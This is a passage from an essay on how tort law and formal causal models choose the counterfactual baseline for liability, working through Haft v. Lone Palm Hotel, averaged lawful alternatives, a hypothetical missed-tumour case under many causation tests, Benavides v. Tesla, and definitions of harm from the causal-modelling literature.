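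A year later, the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Tobriner (1970), in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, held that when an owner provides neither a lifeguard nor a sign, the court should measure liability by the failure to provide a lifeguard. He read the statute as imposing a primary duty to provide a lifeguard but letting some owners put up a sign instead. If owners who did neither could rely on the sign option, the primary duty would have no effect on them. He also noted that an owner can easily assert that a victim would have ignored a sign, while a dead swimmer's family can hardly prove the opposite.

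The court then shifted the burden of proof. The family had shown that a competent lifeguard would very likely have prevented the deaths, and a lifeguard would also have witnessed what happened. Because the motel's own breach had helped create the gap in the evidence, the motel had to prove that a lifeguard would not have made a difference. The court ordered a new trial on that basis.

Tobriner chose the lifeguard for a policy reason, to stop owners from ignoring the statute, rather than by predicting what the motel would have done. On Teng's approach, the comparison is with what would really have happened. The sign is then the natural choice, because a motel in the off-season that had decided to obey the law would surely have bought one. Under Tobriner's choice, the motel could end up paying for deaths that might have happened even if it had complied in the cheapest way.

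But the alternative has a drawback too. Gilboa cites the legal scholar Saul Levmore's point that a comparison with a sign might show a causal link in only 10% of such cases. No family could then prove that causation was more than 50% likely, so no owner would ever pay, even in the one case out of ten where a sign would have saved a life, and owners would have little reason to put up even the sign.

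### Averaging the lawful alternatives

Gilboa proposes that courts combine the alternatives instead of choosing one. In her example, a physician negligently performs a procedure and the patient dies. The physician could reasonably have used either of two other procedures.

| Procedure the court imagines | Chance the patient would have died anyway | Chance the patient would have lived | Breach a cause, at more than 50%? |
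|---|---|---|---|
| First reasonable procedure | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Second reasonable procedure | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Both, given equal weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |

Her calculation for the last row is:

$$1 - (0.6 + 0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The 1 is the probability of the patient's death, which actually happened. The 0.6 and 0.2 in the brackets are the chances of death under the two reasonable procedures, and the 0.5 gives each procedure half the weight. The result is a 60% chance that the patient would have lived if the physician had acted reasonably, which matches the 0.6 in the brackets only by coincidence. Since 60% is more than half, the physician is liable for the whole loss.

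A court could also use proportional liability, which multiplies the loss by the probability that the defendant caused it. For a loss of 1 million, the award is 400,000 (0.4 × 1 million) if the court assumes the first procedure, 800,000 if it assumes the second, and 600,000 if it uses the average.

The method's advantage is that it uses all the evidence, and in this example the weights don't need to be exactly equal. If $w$ is the weight on the first procedure, the chance of survival is $0.8 - 0.4w$, which stays above 50% as long as $w$ is below three quarters. But it is hard to say where $w$ should come from. If it is the probability that this physician would have chosen the first procedure, the court needs evidence of the physician's habits, or of what other physicians do. Gilboa acknowledges that using statistics to pick the alternative is controversial. If equal weights are only a default,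 the answer depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the first procedure comes in three variants, each with a 60% risk of death. Together with the second procedure, there are now four equally weighted options, so the chance of survival drops to exactly 50% and the family loses.

Averaging might not have helped the Hafts either. If a sign had a 10% chance of preventing the deaths, and the sign and lifeguard scenarios were weighted equally, the family would have needed to show that a lifeguard had a better than 90% chance of preventing them. The Court of Appeal doubted whether the evidence proved that a lifeguard would have saved both victims.

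### A warning or a safeguard for an AI agent

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that tidies up a company's shared files. Assume that the law accepts either of two precautions against wrongful deletion: a warning that asks the user to confirm each large deletion, or a safeguard that keeps deleted files for thirty days. The developer provides neither. The agent deletes an accountant's client records, and when someone notices a week later, the records cannot be recovered. Evidence shows that the accountant clicked "yes" on every such warning without reading it.

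Both of these claims are true:

- Selling the agent with no precaution rather than with the safeguard caused the accountant to lose the records rather than keep them.
- Selling the agent with no precaution rather than with the warning did not.

The accountant loses under Broadbent's restriction, because the foil with the safeguard requires the developer to comply in one particular way. The accountant would have a good case if the judges followed *Haft* and saw the safeguard as the main duty and the warning as a substitute for it. Under averaging, strangely, the developer's defence is stronger when the lawful warning is less effective. A useless warning has a 0% chance of preventing the loss and a perfect safeguard has a 100% chance, so the average is exactly 50%, which is not enough for the accountant to win. If the warning had worked on one user in fifty, the average would have been 51%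 and the accountant would have won.

*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes a 2015 crash in which a driver going 107 mph, apparently to record the speed with Snapchat's Speed Filter, hit Wentworth Maynard's car and badly injured him. The app displayed a pop-up asking users not to "Snap and drive", but Maynard sued over the filter, alleging a design defect that encouraged speeding. The natural comparison for that claim is an app without the filter, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone would heed a pop-up.

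Claimants can often choose which conduct to allege was negligent, and so what the court compares it with. CALI's *Negligence* includes a claim against a county over an accident at a transfer station. The allegation about a missing warning failed because the danger was obvious and the plaintiffs already knew about it. They also alleged that the county had designed the station negligently. For that claim, the court would have to compare the station with one designed differently, whether or not it had a sign. The accountant would similarly do best to allege that selling the agent without the thirty-day safeguard was itself negligent.

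### Can the standard of care make the choice?

The main objection to the contrastive view is that it makes the choice of comparison explicit but doesn't settle it. The developer and the accountant can each state a clear four-part claim and still disagree about which one the court should use. Broadbent made much the same objection to Schaffer's earlier remark that the law codifies the appropriate contrasts. Legal questions about causation aren't explicitly contrastive, so the law can hardly have codified which contrasts to use.

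Contrastivists can reply that the standard of care supplies the comparison. Before a court in a negligence case gets to causation, it has to decide what the defendant should have done, and it can reuse that answer. This works more often than the hard cases suggest, because a weak precaution may not have been lawful. Gilboa notes that courts and the *Restatement* have endorsed a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would avoid. Suppose wrongful deletions cost each customer an average of £10 a year, and the safeguard would prevent all of them for £2. A warning that prevents only 5% of the losses leaves £9.50 of harm that the developer could have avoided for £2. On those figures, a warning alone is not reasonable care, so the safeguard is the only lawful comparison left.

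The court can use this reply only if it specifies the duty precisely. A jury that finds the developer "negligent" may mean that the developer should have had the safeguard, or only that it should have done something. Tobriner criticised reading a statute to jurors word for word, because in *Haft* this had left them free to speculate about which alternative applied. A judge could ask the jury to name the missing precaution before considering causation.

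That won't help if the law really permits either precaution. Two medical procedures can both be reasonable, and a legislature may have good reasons to accept a cheap sign from a small motel that couldn't afford a lifeguard. The standard of care then rules out what the defendant did without ranking what it could have done. With new AI products, there may also be no settled standard when the harm occurs, so the court has to set one in the same case, when both sides already know which precaution would have worked. And if a regulator requires "a warning or a technical safeguard", a developer that provides neither will be able to make the motel's argument, and a court will have to decide, as Tobriner did, whether the two options were meant to be equal.

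## One missed tumour decided under each approach

The scan case can now go through every approach, with one change. Until now the radiologist has reacted to the tool's report. Here the radiologist files a report without seeing the tool's, and the hospital combines the two. An *either-check* hospital treats the patient if the tool flags the tumour or the radiologist detects it. A *both-checks* hospital treats the patient only if both happen, perhaps because it wants to spare healthy people needless biopsies. With the same letters as before, the equations for timely treatment are:

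$$T = \max(A, R) \quad \text{(either-check)}, \qquad T = \min(A, R) \quad \text{(both-checks)}$$

In each hospital, $H = 1 - T$. Each check failed that day because of a breach. The tool missed the tumour because the developer had not tested it on this scanner, and the radiologist missed it because they signed off the scan without opening it. For now, assume that proper testing would certainly have produced a flag, that anyone who opened the scan would have seen the tumour, and that timely treatment would have worked. The hospitals and all numbers below are invented.

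| Which checks work | Either-check hospital | Both-checks hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (as happened) | Harm | Harm |
| The tool only | No harm | Harm |
| The radiologist only | No harm | Harm |
| Both | No harm | No harm |

### The but-for test gives opposite answers

Tort law's ordinary rule is to imagine the developer's breach corrected and the radiologist's carelessness unchanged. In the either-check hospital, a flag would have been enough to get the patient treated, so the developer's breach is a but-for cause, and by the same reasoning so is the radiologist's carelessness.

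If the court tests the developer's breach by assuming that the radiologist did the job properly, the breach makes no difference, because the patient would be treated with or without a flag. If the court then tests the radiologist's breach by assuming that the developer complied, neither breach is a cause. The conclusion that nobody caused the harm can't be right, because both broke the law and either could have saved the patient by obeying it.

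In the both-checks hospital, the results reverse. The hospital requires two positive reports, so if the court holds the radiologist's carelessness fixed, a flag from the tool would have changed nothing. The same is true of a positive report from the radiologist if the court holds the tool's failure fixed, so neither breach is a but-for cause. If the court instead assumes that the other party acted lawfully, both breaches are but-for causes.

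A court therefore can't solve the problem by always holding the other party's breach fixed, or by never doing so. Section 27 of the *Restatement* adds to the but-for test, so the court doesn't have to choose between these rules. In the either-check hospital, both breaches already pass the but-for test. In the both-checks hospital, section 27 sets the rival breach aside, if a failure to act counts as an "act". Teng's broad ban on relying on someone else's wrong gives the same results.

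### NESS counts both, but the order may matter

Applying the NESS test doesn't require knowing what the other party would have done. In the either-check hospital, a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm includes a growing tumour, no other route to a diagnosis, no flag from the tool and no detection by the radiologist. If either of the last two is removed, the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the harm, so both failures are causes.

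The both-checks hospital has two sufficient sets. One contains the missing flag and no facts about the radiologist, and the other contains the radiologist's failure and no facts about the tool. Each failure is necessary to its own set, so both are causes here too.

Wright himself would no longer stop there, because he now counts only the omission that first made a safeguard's failure certain. Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to an email list on private law, gives the reason: nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. The tool's blind spot existed before the patient arrived. If nobody would have repaired it in time, the both-checks hospital could no longer catch this tumour on this scanner, and the radiologist's carelessness came too late to matter. The developer is then a cause and the radiologist isn't. (In the either-check hospital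 the rule changes nothing, because the missing flag left the radiologist free to save the patient.)

The both-checks hospital has the same equation as *Saunders System v. Adams* on the usual account, which Robertson follows. On that account, a company leased out a car with no brakes but escaped liability because the driver never braked. In the same message, Wright reports that the court actually found too little evidence that the brakes were defective, and admits that he too had described the case wrongly. If so, *Saunders* doesn't show how the Alabama court would have treated two proven failures.

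According to the philosopher Fischer in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, Wright singled out the driver rather than the company in his earlier papers, because pressing the pedal is the first stage of braking and the process never got as far as the brakes. If the hospital's software ran the tool only after a radiologist had opened the scan, the same reasoning would single out the radiologist.

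Fischer finds neither ranking persuasive and compares the case with a fielder who catches a ball in front of a solid brick wall. It's implausible that the fielder saved the window behind the wall, but nobody would credit the wall either, since the ball never reached it. That seems right for the hospital too, at least when the two reports are filed separately and nobody knows which came first.

Both failures are omissions, so Moore would ask only whether the harm depended on each one. The harm depended on each failure in the either-check hospital, so both parties could be liable there, but neither could be liable in the both-checks hospital because the harm didn't depend on either failure.

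### One cause with two parts

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, every but-for cause is a cause, so in the either-check hospital each failure is a cause by itself. In the both-checks hospital, changing the tool's output alone doesn't prevent the harm, whatever we hold at its actual value. Nor does changing the radiologist's conduct alone. We have to change both:

$$[A \leftarrow 1,\ R \leftarrow 1]\; H = 0$$

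The cause is therefore the pair $A = 0$ and $R = 0$, and each failure is only part of it. This differs from NESS. Halpern proved in 2008 that under a definition modelled on the NESS test, causes are always single factors. Wright and Puppe (2016) think it illogical to call a combination a cause while denying that any of its members is one. Calling each failure "part of a cause" softens the objection, though a lawyer may question what purpose the distinction serves.

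The difference can also disappear if someone adds detail to the model. Suppose the hospital's database records why each patient went untreated, with separate codes for "tool alone failed", "radiologist alone failed" and "both failed". We hold "radiologist alone failed" at its actual value, "no", and imagine the tool flagging the tumour. "Both failed" is now false, so none of the three codes applies and the patient is not harmed in the model. The tool's missing flag is therefore a full cause instead of part of one, as happens with similar variables in Halpern's forest fire. The same reasoning makes the radiologist's failure a full cause.

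But the imagined situation is very odd, because we hold fixed that the radiologist was not the only one to fail even though the tool has flagged the tumour and the radiologist has missed it. The developer's liability shouldn't depend on whether a database has an extra column.

None of this distinguishes the developer from the radiologist, because swapping $A$ and $R$ leaves either equation unchanged. Fischer, discussing the brakes, suggests looking for further evidence to break the tie. Suppose the radiologist at the both-checks hospital could also have phoned a surgeon, who would have treated the patient whatever the tool reported. The radiologist could then have prevented the harm even with the tool's miss held fixed, but a flag from the tool would still not have prevented it unless the radiologist also acted, so the radiologist becomes the only cause.

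Fischer does the same with a driver who could have steered around the pedestrian, but cautions that the harm in that version depends on the failure to steer, not the failure to brake, and perhaps only one of those was negligent. Similarly, the radiologist had a duty to open the scan but may have had no duty to phone anyone.

### Which failure is the better cause?

A normality ordering can distinguish between the two failures in the either-check hospital by treating the one with the more normal witness as the better cause. The witness for the developer's failure is a world in which the tool flags the tumour and the radiologist is still careless. The witness for the radiologist's failure is a world in which the tool misses the tumour and the radiologist detects it.

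Take a purely statistical ordering first. Suppose tools of this kind miss 2% of such tumours, and radiologists sign off 30% of scans unopened. Halpern and Hitchcock don't require an ordering to follow probabilities, but probability is a natural way to rank worlds by frequency. If the two failures are independent, the figures are:

- tool flags, radiologist careless (the developer's witness): 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294
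- tool misses, radiologist careful (the radiologist's witness): 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014
- tool misses, radiologist careless (what happened): 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

Both witnesses are more normal than what happened, so both failures are causes. But the developer's witness is 21 times as probable as the radiologist's, which makes the developer's failure a much better cause.

If radiologists sign off 60% of scans unopened, the probability of the radiologist's witness drops to 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, while that of the actual course of events rises to 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012. The witness is then less normal than what happened, so the radiologist's carelessness isn't a cause. On this ordering, a careless habit stops being a cause once it occurs more than half the time.

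The developer can also choose which cases to count. The 2% miss rate covers every scanner, but the tool may miss nearly all such tumours on this one. If we count only this scanner, a miss is the normal event, and now the developer's failure no longer counts as a cause. This argument gets stronger the more tumours the tool misses on this scanner.

An ordering based on professional duty does not depend on how often people break the rules. Halpern and Hitchcock use the law's scale of fault, which runs from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intentional harm, and treat worse conduct as less normal. A developer that overlooked a test was negligent. A radiologist who knowingly signed off an unopened scan was arguably reckless, meaning that they acted knowing the harm that might follow. The radiologist's witness is now the more normal one, because it leaves only the developer's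 negligence in place, while the developer's witness leaves the radiologist's recklessness. The radiologist's failure is therefore the better cause. If the developer had known about the blind spot and sold the tool anyway, the two failures would be about equally good causes.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an experiment with the same structure as the either-check hospital. A receptionist has no pens left because a professor and an administrative assistant each took one. Both groups often took pens, but only the assistants were allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, and they tended to disagree that the assistant did. A replication found a smaller gap, 4.05 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale. So a rule can lead people to judge two common acts differently. The experiment doesn't settle what happens when the rule and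 the frequencies favour different answers, as they do here.

In the both-checks hospital, the harm is avoided only if both checks work. The two failures therefore share a single witness, so no ordering can rank one above the other.

### Worlds in which everyone obeys the law

Andreas, Armgardt and Gunther (2022), in *Counterfactuals for causal responsibility in legal contexts*, wanted a test that handles overdetermination without losing the but-for test's simplicity. They think the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition is too complicated for most lawyers, and that the modified definition fails to identify individual causes. They start from Armgardt's 2018 idea of *normatively ideal worlds*, in which everyone involved does what the law requires. Armgardt's test is whether the harm would have been absent if all of them had acted lawfully.

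The test works for the two fires, because there would have been no fire if both arsonists had obeyed the law. But it has two gaps. In some ideal worlds, lightning burns the house down anyway. The test also judges everyone involved as a group, which could include the homeowner, who was sitting in the back garden.

Andreas and colleagues close the first gap by ranking the ideal worlds. An ideal world is more relevant the more facts it shares with the actual one, and only the most relevant worlds count. There was no lightning in the actual world, so worlds with lightning are excluded.

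For the second gap, they use iterated conditionals, which put one "if" inside another. If neither arsonist had started a fire, it would have been true that the house would burn down if one of them did. The same doesn't hold for the homeowner. If there had been no fires and nobody in the garden, it would have been true that the house would stay standing if the homeowner sat there.

In the final version they express this second requirement more simply. A person is causally responsible for a harm if they belong to some group $G$ that meets two conditions:

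1. If everyone in $G$ had acted lawfully, the harm would not have happened.
2. If only some members of $G$ had acted lawfully, the harm would still have happened.

The group can be a single person, in which case the second condition excludes nothing and only the but-for test remains. It can also have more than two members. In one of their examples, nine of eleven directors vote to go on selling a toxic product when six votes would have stopped the sales. Any four of the nine form a suitable group, because their votes added to the two already cast for stopping would have made six, and three would not have been enough. Each of the nine belongs to such a group and is therefore responsible.

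In the both-checks hospital, lawful conduct by the developer or the radiologist alone would not have saved the patient, so neither is a suitable group by itself, but the two together are. Each is therefore individually responsible, which is a stronger conclusion than the one reached under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

The either-check hospital is the harder test, but the proposal still avoids the bad result there by falling back on the ordinary but-for test. The developer and the radiologist as a pair fail the second condition, which uses the iterated conditional. Had both checks worked, then, had the tool failed after all, the radiologist would have caught the tumour. But the definition requires only that at least one group meet both conditions. The developer alone meets them, since a properly tested tool would have saved the patient, and so does the radiologist alone.

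It also wrongly counts pre-empted factors as causes, as Andreas and colleagues concede in a footnote. For example, a fire that arrived after the house had already burned down would count as a cause of the damage.

The ranking of worlds also helps developers, apparently unintentionally. Suppose the law required only a respectable test, which could have led to a repaired tool or left the blind spot in place. If the blind spot remains, the tumour still goes unflagged and untreated and the harm still occurs, so that world shares more facts with the actual world and ranks higher. The developer then escapes responsibility, even in the either-check hospital, because a lawful test might have missed the blind spot.

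### Changing what replaces the untested tool

So far, the right conduct has always produced a flag and treatment has always worked. In the next example, timely treatment averts the harm with probability 0.8. The setting is still the either-check hospital, and the developer could lawfully have supplied a tested tool, left the hospital with an older one, or supplied none.

| What replaces the untested tool | Chance of detection | Chance of averting the harm | Above 0.5? |
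|---|---|---|---|
| A tested tool | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Yes |
| An older tool | 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 | No |
| No tool, and the radiologist may react | 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576 | Yes |
| No tool, with the carelessness held fixed | 0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | No |

The family wins only if detection is more than 62.5% likely, because 0.625 × 0.8 is 0.5. In contrastive terms, supplying the untested tool rather than a tested one probably caused the harm, but supplying it rather than the older tool probably didn't. Both claims can be true, so the family and the developer could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about who should win.

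The last two rows have the same patient, the same hospital and no tool, and differ only in the assumption about the radiologist. Anyone who opened this scan would have seen the tumour, so the 0.72 is the chance that this radiologist would have opened it, knowing that no software would check it. In the first two rows the radiologist stays careless, which isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a radiologist who had a tool to rely on in either case would have had no reason to behave differently.

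The family still loses if we average the lawful alternatives, as Gilboa proposes. If the radiologist may react to having no tool and each alternative has equal weight, the average is (0.56 + 0.28 + 0.576) ÷ 3, or 0.472, even though two of the three alternatives would probably have saved the patient.

The claim against the radiologist is much simpler. A radiologist who opened the scan would have seen the tumour, so the chance of averting the harm is 0.8 whatever tool the hospital had.

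### The verdicts side by side

"Both" means that the developer's failure and the radiologist's failure each count. The frequency rows use the 2% and 30% figures. The contrastive rows cover only the developer and use the probabilities from the last example.

| Approach | Either-check hospital | Both-checks hospital |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, other party's breach held fixed | Both | Neither |
| But-for test, other party imagined acting lawfully | Neither | Both |
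| *Restatement*, sections 26 and 27 | Both | Both, if a failure to act is an "act" |
| NESS test | Both | Both |
| Wright's current rule for failed safeguards | Both | Developer only |
| Moore's dependence test for omissions | Both can be liable | Neither can be liable |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Both | The pair is one cause, each failure a part |
| Normality ordering by frequency | Developer's failure is the better cause | Tie |
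| Normality ordering by professional duty | Radiologist's failure is the better cause | Tie |
| Andreas and colleagues | Both | Both |
| Contrast with a tested tool | Cause (0.56) | Not a cause if the carelessness is held fixed |
| Contrast with an older tool | Not a cause (0.28) | Not a cause if the carelessness is held fixed |
| Contrast with no tool | Cause (0.576), or not (0) if the carelessness is held fixed | No verdict, because the hospital's rule needs two checks |

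## What should stand in place of the AI system or its output

The family in the scan case wins if the court imagines a tested tool and loses if it imagines an older one. The kind of legal claim affects this choice, because each kind sets its own standard for what the defendant should have done.

If the family says the hospital shouldn't have used the tool on this scanner, the claim is for negligent deployment, and the obvious replacement is whatever the hospital would have used instead. If they say the developer should have built the tool differently, the claim is for defective design, and the replacement is the same tool with the missing feature. In a claim for failure to warn, only the warning changes. If this hospital's copy of the tool had a fault that other copies lacked, the family would allege a manufacturing defect, and the court would imagine the tool working as the developer intended.

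| Replacement | Claim it fits | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | Negligent deployment | The claimant, if the old way of working would have avoided the harm |
| A careful human | Negligent deployment, where a person should have done the task | The claimant |
| The same system with a safeguard | Defective design | The claimant |
| The same system with a better warning | Failure to warn | The developer, if users ignore warnings |
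| A competing or earlier system | Defective design, as evidence of what was possible | The developer, if the other systems had the same weakness |
| The system working to its specification | Manufacturing defect, or a dispute with a supplier | The developer, if the specification was the problem |

The last column gives only tendencies. A hospital would favour comparing its tool with an unaided radiologist who would also have missed the tumour.

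### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The parties in *Benavides v. Tesla* have argued over nearly all of these replacements. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo on April 25, 2019, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, and McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

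The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. It went straight through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and the Benavides estate compared the car with a 2019 Model S that also had software that stopped Autopilot from working on roads like this one (a geofence), a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and brakes and alerts that responded to objects outside the car's lane. They also said Tesla should have given better warnings.

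These additions would have prevented the crash in different ways. Automatic brakes could have worked without McGee doing anything. An alert would have worked only if he looked up, which is plausible, since he told police that he braked the minute he sat up. According to Tesla's manual, the collision warning system monitored up to 525 feet ahead. At 62 mph a car takes nearly six seconds to cover that distance, so an alert near the limit of the range could have given him time to stop.

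A geofence would have turned Autopilot off and left McGee in the car with his phone, so it would have helped only if he drove more carefully without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought that he had become complacent and summed up his attitude as "My car's got it". But she accepted that it would be speculative to say he wouldn't have been using his phone without Autopilot. Alan Moore, their other expert, agreed that McGee could still have been distracted and crashed.

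Those concessions weaken the geofence theory but don't defeat it, because the plaintiffs had to show only that McGee would probably have avoided the crash. Cummings also compared the system with the version Tesla released in a later recall, and said its changes would probably have led to McGee's suspension from Autopilot by the day of the crash. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got around them by parking and starting again. This comparison has the same gap as the geofence theory, since McGee could also have reached for his phone while suspended.

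In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) compared the car with other manufacturers' cars. It had tested the top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and found that none could have avoided the collision in those conditions. Only one model that year, the Cadillac CT-6, had a geofence, and only four used a camera to watch the driver.

The tests are a fair reply to the claim about automatic brakes, at least if no carmaker could have built better ones. Tesla said that brakes responding to objects outside the lane would also have responded to phantom threats and caused other accidents. If so, the law probably didn't require them, however much they would have helped Benavides and Angulo. But the tests held fixed McGee's speed, his foot on the accelerator and his failure to look up, so they couldn't rebut the claim about the geofence, which was that a driver without Autopilot would have behaved differently.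 Tesla answered that claim separately, saying that McGee knew the road, had braked for that stop sign dozens of times, and would have been just as reckless with Autopilot off.

Florida's law on defective design allows both kinds of comparison. One test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which suggests using a Model S with a safeguard as the replacement. The other is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, the natural replacement is the car Tesla led people to expect. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that if the radar detected something dense ahead, the car "should not hit that". McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, although he didn't get this expectation from Musk. The plaintiffs could use Tesla's publicity to set a baseline higher than any car on the road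 had reached. Tesla objected that many of Musk's statements were about future cars.

Tesla also argued that McGee was the "sole" but-for cause, because he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. His admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but not that it was the only one. If a safeguard would also have prevented the crash, its absence was a but-for cause too. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the court largely rejected the argument about sole blame before the trial.

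In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, Insurance Journal reports. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share of his compensation was $23.1 million. Its share for Benavides's estate was $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled.

The 33% is a share of blame, not an estimate of the chance that a safeguard would have prevented the crash, and it doesn't show which safeguard the jurors had in mind. Tesla used this uncertainty to ask for a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories was unsupported by the evidence. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it.

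Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber and other business groups have asked the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out. If the court agrees with the Chamber, claimants may be unable to compare a car with a version that has a safeguard most rivals lack. An industry could then protect itself by adopting new safeguards slowly. Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot cases since the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, so other trial courts may get few chances to consider the question.

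### A system that meets its specification

Tesla said that it had designed the emergency brakes to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. By that account, the brakes met their specification. If the counterfactual replaces them with a system that also meets that specification, the car still hits the Tahoe.

In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (2026), Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi use this baseline to divide liability among the parts of an autonomous system, such as an emergency braking system. To test a part, they replace it with one that meets its specification and recalculate what the system would have done. As in Andreas and colleagues' definition for people, a group of parts is a cause if correcting all of them would have prevented the failure but correcting only some would not.

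In one of their examples, a speedometer, a radar and a control unit together determine how hard a car brakes. The system fails if the braking force reaches 250 units, which is more than the hardware can take. All three parts give readings that are too high.

| Parts that meet their specification | Braking force | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| None (as happened) | 326 | Yes |
| Speedometer | 262 | Yes |
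| Radar | 297.5 | Yes |
| Control unit | 317 | Yes |
| Speedometer and control unit | 253 | Yes |
| Radar and control unit | 288.5 | Yes |
| Speedometer and radar | 239.5 | No |

The cause is the speedometer and the radar together. The method divides liability between them by how far the force would still exceed the limit if only the other part had met its specification. The force is 47.5 over with a good radar and the bad speedometer, and 12 over with a good speedometer and the bad radar. The speedometer's share is 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 12), or about 80%, and the radar's is about 20%. The control unit's supplier pays nothing, even though its part was faulty too, because correcting it along with either of the others would not have brought the force below 250.

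The method also never assigns liability to a part that meets its specification. Aryan and colleagues intend the method for contracts between manufacturers and suppliers, where this makes sense because a supplier that delivered exactly what the manufacturer ordered shouldn't have to pay if the order was wrong.

A roadside bystander never agreed to the specification, though, and may well be suing because it was too weak. Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws to future work. They compared their shares with Shapley values, a standard game-theory method for dividing a joint result, and the two usually agreed on randomly generated systems. That comparison checks the arithmetic but can't show that the specification is the right baseline.

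### A default outcome or a default action

A victim who can't rely on a specification needs some other standard for how things should have gone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a *default utility*. They give each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for the person affected, and choose another number, $d$, as the level that the person could properly expect. An action then harms someone if it meets two conditions:

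1. The actual outcome is worse than the default, so $u(o) < d$.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition is Schaffer's four-part contrast, tested using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. Because that definition allows facts to be held fixed, Beckers and colleagues add a stricter category. An action *strictly harms* someone only if the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have been worse for them.

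Their main example is an autonomous car carrying a man called Bob. It detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the software doesn't alert Bob. It steers into the safety fence, and he is hurt, but less badly than if it had hit the other car. Bob says he would have swerved around the other car if the software had alerted him.

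| What replaces steering into the fence | What stays fixed | Outcome for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as happened) | – | 0.5 |
| The car carries straight on | Nothing | 0 |
| The car carries straight on | The fact that it didn't hit the stationary car | 1 |
| The car alerts Bob, and he is right about his driving | Nothing | 1 |

Suppose $d$ is 1, meaning that Bob could expect to arrive uninjured. Steering into the fence is then a harm under the third row, but that row describes a car that continues straight towards an obstacle without hitting it, which is a poor basis for compensation. Under the manufacturer's comparison, in the second row, the software left Bob better off, so there is no strict harm. The same manoeuvre is a strict harm under Bob's comparison, in the fourth row.

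A court applying the ordinary but-for test would ignore the third row and ask whether the law required an alert. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle that question, but they say their analysis offers a precise statement of what the two sides disagree about. Here it does, by showing that the manufacturer's model has two options and Bob's has three.

The default can change the answer even when the causal facts are the same. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. This harms the waiter in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but in much of Europe, where he can't, the customer has only failed to do him a kindness. The distinction is sensible, but someone has to decide what people are entitled to expect, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

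Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action*. They measure harm by how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken that action:

$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\; U_{\text{default action}} - U_{\text{actual action}})$$

Benefit is defined the same way, with the two terms swapped. When the outcome of the default action is uncertain, one averages over the possible outcomes. For a new drug the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it might be standard clinical practice. Comparing against a default action is closer to how a negligence court reasons, because the default is something the defendant could have done.

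Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the calculation compares the prescription with itself and the harm comes out as zero, even though the drug obviously injured the patient. This is a good objection to a general definition of harm. It matters less in a negligence case, because a doctor who followed sound guidelines probably wasn't in breach, but it would matter more if the patient sued the drug's manufacturer for a defect.

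### Safer on average, and the single case

Richens and colleagues' most useful example is about the difference between an average and an individual. Half the people with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If we assume that the effects of treatment don't depend on whether the patient would have recovered anyway, the figures are:

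| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 | 0.8 |
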